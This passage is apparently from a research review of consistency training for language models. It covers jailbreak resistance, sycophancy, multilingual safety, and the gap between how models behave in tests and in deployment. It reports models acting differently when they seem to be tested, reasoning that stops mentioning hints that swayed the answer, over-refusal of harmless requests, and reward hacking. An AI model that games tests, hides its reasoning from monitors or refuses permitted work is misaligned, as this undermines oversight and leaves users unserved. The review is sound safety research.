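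The starting score is also suspiciously low. A model can score near zero because it refuses or because its answers are too vague or garbled to be useful. Some of these were base models that had just been trained on a narrow task, so they may not have been good at refusing. Consistency training could have restored their ability to write useful answers, including harmful ones. Two results fit this explanation. The models trained with BCT had the lowest MMLU scores and averaged only 0.015 on StrongREJECT. Across all runs, harmful compliance also tended to rise slightly more when the original fault fell more (a correlation of −0.23).

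An appendix to the paper describes the same increase as an improvement in safety. But higher scores on this benchmark are worse, as the main text and the figure caption correctly state.

### Why other studies saw sycophancy fall

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT made models less sycophantic, while Africa and Mani found the reverse with methods of the same names. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models each study started from. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary Gemma and Gemini models, which usually behave well on clean prompts, so training them to match their responses to clean prompts spread good behavior. Africa and Mani used deliberately sycophantic models, which gave bad answers even on clean prompts, and training copied those answers.

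This makes sense in general, but it fits the details poorly. In Africa and Mani's example, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 in the clean prompt. In the wrapped prompt, the user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so the model's answer can be wrong but can't be sycophantic. Training the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one should make it work out the answer.

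The difference could have other causes. The models may have lost ability, as their MMLU scores suggest. Africa and Mani also seem to have recomputed the clean target at each step from the model in training, while Irpan and colleagues fixed it before training began. With a stop-gradient but no frozen copy, the reference could have got worse during training. To separate these explanations, someone would need to apply the fixed-target version to the same sycophantic models and check their clean answers before and after, which nobody has done.

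The artificial faults are a limitation too. A habit that a model picks up from 20 arithmetic examples may be easier to remove or strengthen than one that developed over months of ordinary training. Africa and Mani acknowledge that their models may be poor stand-ins for naturally faulty ones, and they didn't test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. They recommend fixing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and retesting for safety afterwards.

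### Filtering out bad references

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues protected against bad references more directly by keeping only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. After BCT on such examples, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

Filtering makes the reference better than the model's average behavior. But requests that the model answers in both forms never enter the training set. Consistency training therefore can't directly fix these worst cases, where the model is reliably unsafe, although it may improve them indirectly.

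A filter also depends on how many of the bad answers it catches and on how many there were to begin with. Let u be the share of clean answers that are bad and m the share of bad answers that the filter misses. If it keeps every good answer, the share of bad answers in the filtered data is

um / (um + 1 − u).

Suppose the filter misses one bad answer in ten. If u is 5%, only about 0.5% of the remaining answers are bad. If u is 78%, which is roughly how often the sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers, 26% are still bad. The same filter therefore leaves a much larger share of bad answers when the model behaves badly, which is when filtering is more needed.

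The reference can instead come from a different model. In the reward-hacking experiment, Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with answers from an 8B Llama model without the fault, and the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When the replacements came from the much stronger 70B model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The two starting figures come from identical conditions, with no answers replaced, so differences of about five points can arise by chance. The larger differences suggest that an answer's source matters as well as its quality, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

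### English as the reference for other languages

When the inputs are translations of the same request, the reference is often obvious. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language it had less training data for.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety learned mainly from English does not carry over reliably to other languages, especially lower-resource ones. The aim is then to make the model as safe in its weaker languages as it is in English, without making it less safe in English.

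Qin and colleagues did this with their frozen teacher. They gave it the English version of each request and instructed it to reason in English before answering in the student's language.

They report how often harmful prompts succeeded in ten languages, counting unintelligible answers as successes. Their main results list eight languages and the ten-language average, from which we can work out the combined average for the other two, English and Chinese. These two stronger languages improved along with the weaker ones. On the MultiJail benchmark, the combined English and Chinese average fell from about 10% to under 1% for Qwen3 8B, and from about 7% to under 1% for Llama 3 8B.

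This improvement likely happened because the instruction to reason first made the teacher better than the model's ordinary English behavior. A frozen copy of that ordinary behavior could not explain the improvement by itself. The training data also included English prompts, so the student could learn from the better teacher in English too. When Qin and colleagues removed the reasoning instruction, the average success rate across the ten languages rose from 10.0% to 15.6% for Qwen and from 2.0% to 7.0% for Llama.

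The results also show that a good reference can turn bad during training. With a frozen teacher, the average success rate for Qwen fell from 21.7% to 10.0%. Blending 1% of the student into the teacher at each step lowered the rate only to 12.0%, and blending in 5% raised it to 35.5%, leaving the model less safe than before training. On a second benchmark, small updates did slightly better than a frozen teacher, but 5% updates were again much worse.

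*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful prompts in English. Applying Zhao and colleagues' method, which matches other languages to the strongest one, reduced that number to zero. But in Hebrew, the number of unsafe answers rose from 109 to 135. A good reference protected English here but didn't guarantee that every weaker language would improve.

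English isn't always the right standard, either. Zhao and colleagues defend using the dominant language as the reference because safety rules apply to users everywhere, but they treat differences in cultural values as a separate and harder problem. A request for bomb instructions is dangerous in any language, but whether a joke about religion is acceptable may depend on where the user lives. If it does, copying the English answer would remove a difference that should exist.

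### Tests and real use

Choosing a reference is harder when a model behaves better because it seems to be under test. Training it to behave the same way in real use has an obvious appeal, since the test behavior is better. But developers rely on tests to find out how a model will behave in real use, which is a reason to match its test behavior to its real-use behavior instead.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a method with this problem in mind. The method, introduced in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, matches how often a model does something across related prompts. They propose using the model's behavior on prompts that resemble real use as the reference. Training would then make the model misbehave in tests as often as it does in deployment.

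Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of test-like prompts and 10% of deployment-like ones. If training works perfectly, the choice of reference leads to these rates:

| Reference | Test-like prompts | Deployment-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2% | 10% |
| Test behavior | 2% | 2% |
| Average of the two | 6% | 6% |
| Deployment behavior | 10% | 10% |

The last row shows deliberate leveling down. The model gets worse in tests and no better in real use, but a test now reveals the 10% that tests of the original model missed. The second row describes a much safer model, if the training also changes how the model behaves in deployment. A developer can check this only with more tests, and a model that behaves well in every imitation of deployment but badly in real deployment would produce the same test results as a safe model.

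Using deployment behavior as the reference doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it can reveal a possible problem if the trained model starts to misbehave in tests. If the trained model doesn't start to misbehave, either the original model behaves the same in both settings or the training failed to bring out the difference.

The researchers don't recommend deploying the resulting model, at least for now. They suggest keeping it alongside the main model and comparing the two on the same tests. A large difference would be a warning that the main model may be adjusting its behavior to the test, but not proof, because consistency training can also change other behavior. They also raise the possibility of following consistency training with ordinary safety training, which could then target misbehavior that tests had exposed, but they are unsure whether this is a good idea.

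They are cautious mainly because some earlier training pressure caused the model to behave differently in tests. Consistency training adds an opposing pressure without removing the first one. The model might satisfy both by behaving consistently only when it recognizes that someone is training or testing it for consistency. Developers would then see matching rates and trust their tests more, even though the model still behaved differently in real use. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can worsen faults a model already has.

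Developers can't remove every sign of a test from a test prompt, so they have no clean version to use as the reference. They can vary how realistic a prompt looks, for example by adding tool use or paraphrasing it repeatedly, and treat the most realistic versions as the reference. But if the model recognizes those as tests too, training will match its behavior on one kind of test to its behavior on another.

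The reference could also drift, because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt. If teaching the model to misbehave in tests raised its misbehavior on deployment-like prompts from 10% to 13%, the tests would reflect the new rate and overstate the original one. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that holds each reference rate at its initial value. They didn't use it in their sycophancy experiments, where they had little reason to expect drift, but it would matter here.

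So far this is only a proposal. Imran and colleagues have tested their method on sycophancy in two fairly small models, and leave test-dependent behavior to future work. As a control, they also trained a model for consistency between two copies of the same clean prompt. Repeating this with two copies of the same test prompt would show how much misbehavior the fine-tuning causes by itself, and so how much of any increase in misbehavior during tests reflects what the original model does in deployment.

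## Can a model become consistent by refusing too much, losing skill or hiding its reasons?

Yes, language models have done all three. Training can close the gap between a model's behavior on clean and wrapped prompts, as intended, and still cause problems that the loss doesn't measure. The model may refuse harmless requests, get worse at math problems or hide the reasons for its answers.

### Why harmful examples can't rule out refusing everything

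Training against jailbreaks usually pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers. A model could learn any of these rules from such pairs:

| Rule | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Plain harmless | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is harmful | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse what is harmful or looks like a disguise | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
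| Refuse everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The loss covers only harmful requests, where the three rules agree, so it is the same whichever rule the model learns. The middle rule is easy to learn by mistake because every request framed as fiction in the training data should be refused. A model that learned it would refuse a novelist who asks for a scene between two bank robbers.

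This is closer to collapse than to leveling down in the strict sense, because the model still refuses plain harmful requests.

### Safer but less helpful

Irpan and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They counted successful attacks on two sets of disguised harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. They also counted how often the model answered two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak requests imitate the style of a jailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

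| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

On average, BCT cut attack success from 57.5% to 5.7%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5%. ACT had a smaller effect on both, cutting attack success to 38.1% and the share of harmless requests answered to 88.3%. For each point lost in harmless requests answered, BCT reduced attack success by 2.8 points and ACT by 3.5. With only 191 harmless prompts in total, that difference could easily be chance, and ACT may have had the same effect as BCT on this model, only weaker.

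The four Gemma models fared better. BCT lowered their helpfulness by about three to five points, and ACT barely lowered it. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut average attack success from 58% to 19%, and the model answered a slightly larger share of harmless requests than before. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to detect harmful requests more narrowly, so that it misses many attacks but rarely flags a harmless request.

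On all five models, BCT reduced helpfulness more on WildJailbreak than on XSTest. We would expect this if the models had partly learned the middle rule and were refusing anything that looked like a disguise. But on the two Gemma 2 models, the difference is only about one prompt.

Ordinary users would notice fewer refusals than these figures suggest, because the test prompts all look harmful. Irpan and colleagues also chose each method's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less. On a deliberately difficult sample of harmless requests, the researchers agreed with their automatic grader only 79% of the time about whether the model had refused.

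### Would harmless examples fix it?

Developers normally prevent over-refusal by also training on harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would solve the problem. This is plausible because a model that refused everything would then have a high loss. But they didn't test it, and nobody else seems to have tested it for consistency training against jailbreaks.

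The type of harmless example probably matters. Plain harmless requests would teach a model not to refuse everything, but it could still refuse any request that uses a disguise, such as a fictional frame. To prevent that, the training data would also need harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones, with helpful answers as the targets.

Harmless examples can't replace the harmful ones, either. Wolf and Kudriashov trained models to ignore differences in how software splits a prompt into tokens. When they trained one model on harmless prompts alone, the success rate of attacks fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%, even though the model's activations on unusually split harmful prompts had moved most of the way toward its activations on the normal versions.

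Better targets might help as well. In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to volunteer safety warnings, such as a warning about choking when a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt contained the relevant safety fact and an instruction to answer helpfully and not refuse. The student saw only the user's question. After OPCT, two of the three models did at least as well as before on harmless questions about similar topics. The third model's score, for Llama 3.1 8B, dropped from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader counted only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it would have missed longer answers that were unhelpful.

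### Lost skill

Han and colleagues also trained three models to resist jailbreaks, using BCT and OPCT on 100 harmful requests. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), math problems (MATH-500) and precise instructions (IFEval). Each cell lists the three scores in that order.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 89.2 / 84.3% | 39.4 / 87.6 / 45.3% | 43.4 / 88.6 / 68.4% |
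| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 80.8 / 84.1% | 16.7 / 57.4 / 76.9% | 37.9 / 59.2 / 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 90.6 / 74.1% | 3.5 / 6.8 / 10.2% | 57.6 / 88.4 / 62.1% |

OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, kept most of its skill after OPCT but scored only 3.5% on the science questions after BCT. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the BCT-trained model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues report that it also refused many more harmless requests than the OPCT-trained model, so it may have been refusing the benchmark questions too. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it refused to answer or no longer could.

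Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each target. The attackers got past the untrained models' refusals on 94% to 100% of harmful requests, but succeeded on at most 1.2% against models trained with OPCT. They never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b trained with BCT, but that model could barely answer anything, which made it trivially hard to exploit. OPCT did better than BCT on the two Qwen models, where the attackers succeeded against BCT on 17% and 12% of requests according to the detailed results, or 12% and 4% according to the main text.

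However, OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's math score by 22 points, in addition to the drop in its science score mentioned earlier. These losses are hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

The comparison between the two methods was also uneven. For gpt-oss-20b, BCT made nine passes through the data, or roughly 110 updates, compared with about 20 updates for OPCT, and its learning rate was ten times higher. Irpan and colleagues made only one pass with BCT and saw much less damage. After their jailbreak training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below the untrained model's score in their sycophancy experiments, and two Gemma 3 models lost nothing. So BCT doesn't necessarily destroy a model's skills, but long training on a small set of refusals might.

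This loss of skill is a side effect of fine-tuning. The training pairs don't include science or math questions, so getting worse at them doesn't make the model's answers to the pairs more consistent. Researchers could measure how much the consistency objective contributes to the loss by training the same model to refuse plain requests for the same number of steps, with no disguised ones in the training data. Han and colleagues don't report such a control.

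The loss of accuracy in Wolf and Kudriashov's models also seems to be a side effect, because the objective doesn't require it. Wolf and Kudriashov proved that changing how a prompt is split into tokens leaves the best possible answers unchanged, as long as the answers themselves are split normally.

### Side effects of matching internal states

ACT often did less harm than BCT in Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests, but experiments by Gautam and colleagues make it doubtful that matching a model's internal states is less harmful than training it on text. They tested ACT alongside two related methods. MLPCT matches activations inside part of each layer, and AttCT matches where the model directs its attention.

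MLPCT, the method mentioned earlier, stopped a model from taking on the personas of people described in its prompt but made its answers worse when those people were harmless. Before training, ratings of how well-intentioned its answers were ranged from 65 out of 100 for Cleopatra to 100 for Marie Curie. After training, all 20 harmless figures scored exactly 60, and all 24 harmful ones scored exactly 100. These scores suggest that the model may have settled on nearly the same answer within each group, though the grading may instead have gone wrong.

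AttCT kept the average rating for harmless figures high, at 98, but the model still adopted harmful personas 49% of the time, down from 93%.

BCT scored 100 for everyone, but it also stopped the model from adopting harmless personas, which it had done 97% of the time before. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect, so the model had apparently learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. That is a reasonable default, but the ratings don't measure whether the model would still play Marie Curie for a teacher who asked.

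Activation-level methods did worst on a problem that builds up over a conversation. When a user keeps rejecting its answers without explanation, Gemma 3 27B starts to write replies that resemble emotional distress. Gautam and colleagues continued this for 20 turns and had another model rate each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. On a set of math puzzles, BCT reduced the average from 4.50 to 0.54. All three activation-level methods increased signs of distress and didn't reduce how often the model used an option to delete itself, probably because they compare activations only on shared text, while the frustration develops in the model's own replies.

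Even successful training can make other behavior worse. After BCT made Gemma calmer under rejection, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pushing for dangerous information. Training can also improve behavior it didn't target. BCT on jailbreak data cut the influence of users' wrong suggestions by more than half and lowered frustration to 0.81, though it didn't reduce the success rate of jailbreaks (51%).

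The rise in jailbreaks is a side effect, since no training pair compared refusals with anything, and it is a reason to test behaviors that seem unrelated to the training. In a summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching internal states only where the wrapped text has a clear counterpart in the clean prompt, and using BCT when the problem develops over the course of a response.

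### Models that stop mentioning what swayed them

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that something improper influenced the answer. If a model writes "the user seems to prefer B" and then chooses B, a reader can spot the problem.

BCT trains the model on saved answers that it wrote without seeing a hint, so those answers never mention one. The model can therefore lower its loss by following hints less often or by mentioning them less often.

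Imran and colleagues tested whether models learn to stop mentioning hints that still change their answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on much harder questions with six kinds of hint, five of them new. They counted how often the response mentioned the hint when adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested one.

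After BCT, both models mentioned hints much less often, even kinds that weren't in the training data. Control models, for which the clean prompt was used both to generate the responses and to train on them, mentioned hints about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop. Half of the BCT examples were ordinary instructions, but these didn't prevent the drop. They contain no misleading hints, so they give a model no practice in mentioning them.

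Part of the decline could come from how Imran and colleagues measured it. A model that is unsure of a hard question sometimes switches to the suggested answer by chance, and it may be less likely to mention the hint in those cases. Suppose that the hint caused 20 of 30 switches and chance caused the other 10, and that the model mentions the hint in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. It then mentions the hint in 73% of all switches. If training eliminates 15 of the switches that the hint caused and changes nothing else, that rate falls to 57%, although the model is as candid as before about each kind of switch. This can't be the whole explanation, because another method described below reduced Llama's switching on the new hints about as much as BCT did, without a significant drop in candor.

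Of the harms in this section so far, this one comes closest to leveling down. The clean answer is a good guide to which option the model should choose, but not to what it should disclose, because the clean prompt has no hint to mention. As the model's responses to wrapped prompts came to resemble the clean ones during training, they became worse at disclosing the hint.

OPCT might have the same problem. Its teacher sees only the clean prompt, so it would assign a very low probability to remarks about the user's suggestion, and training would make the student less likely to produce them. Han and colleagues didn't measure this, but in one of their examples gpt-oss-20b still made such remarks after OPCT. The user asked for an "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong answer about kinetic energy was right. The model noted the request in its reasoning, pointed out that the suggested answer was wrong and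 chose the correct one.

### Matching outcomes instead of answers

Imran and colleagues designed rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) to avoid this pressure. It compares only how often a chosen outcome occurs, such as picking the answer that the user suggested:

1. Sample 128 answers to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped prompt.
2. Calculate the share of answers that pick the suggested option. Call it c for the clean prompt and w for the wrapped one.
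3. Give each answer to the wrapped prompt the reward −(w − c)(T − w), where T is 1 if the answer picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make answers with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from a fixed copy of the model.

Suppose the model picks an option 40% of the time when the user suggests it and 5% of the time otherwise. An answer that picks that option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. A response that mentions the user's suggestion and rejects it gets the same +0.14 as one that ignores it. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero.

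RMCT reduced switching less than BCT did on the kind of hint used in training. On the new hints, the two methods did about equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, RMCT reduced switching on the new hints on average, but BCT had no significant effect, mainly because it made the model more likely to stick with a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

RMCT didn't significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the new hints, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned them more often on average. But gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind of hint used in training less often. When Imran and colleagues trained on two kinds of hint instead of one, RMCT also reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than BCT did. A likely reason is that responses that mention a hint often follow it too. Penalizing responses that follow a hint therefore also discourages mentioning it, even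 though the reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the hint.

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computing. BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to make a significant difference, while RMCT needed only 64. But with 256 answers generated for each question, those 64 questions produce 16,384 answers, four times the number of examples in the main BCT runs. The evidence is limited to two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions. The measure of candor was lenient, because it counted even indirect references that someone monitoring the model might miss.

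RMCT doesn't solve the other problems in this section. Its reward treats every option except the suggested one alike, so a different wrong answer earns as much as the right one. Accuracy on questions without hints changed little in these experiments, but nothing in the reward keeps it from falling. If researchers used RMCT to match refusal rates on harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect match. They would need to include harmless pairs too, so that the model also learned to match a low refusal rate.

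### When the user is right

A model should ignore a user's baseless opinion but not a correct objection. Most of these experiments can't show whether a trained model still makes that distinction. Every user suggestion in Han and colleagues' training and test data is wrong, so a model that ignored all suggestions would get a perfect score. Imran and colleagues trained on arguments, which should change a model's answer when they are good, but all of theirs supported wrong answers. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore "too much information" and that their tests weren't exhaustive.

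Text added to a prompt can also reveal danger. A question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix is harmless by itself, but not if the user has just threatened to poison someone. Training the model to answer as if the threat weren't there would make it less safe. The filter Irpan and colleagues used, described earlier, keeps such cases out of the training data.

Losing the ability to accept a correct objection is leveling down in the strict sense. Suppose a model answers 60% of some questions correctly on its own and 85% when a user correctly points out a mistake. If training makes it respond as if the user had not objected, its accuracy after a correct objection falls from 85% to 60%. Freezing the reference doesn't help, because the model's answers to the clean prompt are the less accurate ones here and can't include anything that only the user knows.

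Gupta and colleagues observed this loss in the experiment described earlier, where correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Developers could prevent this by using the answer given after the objection as the reference whenever the user is right. But then they would need to know the right answers, and consistency training is meant to work without them.
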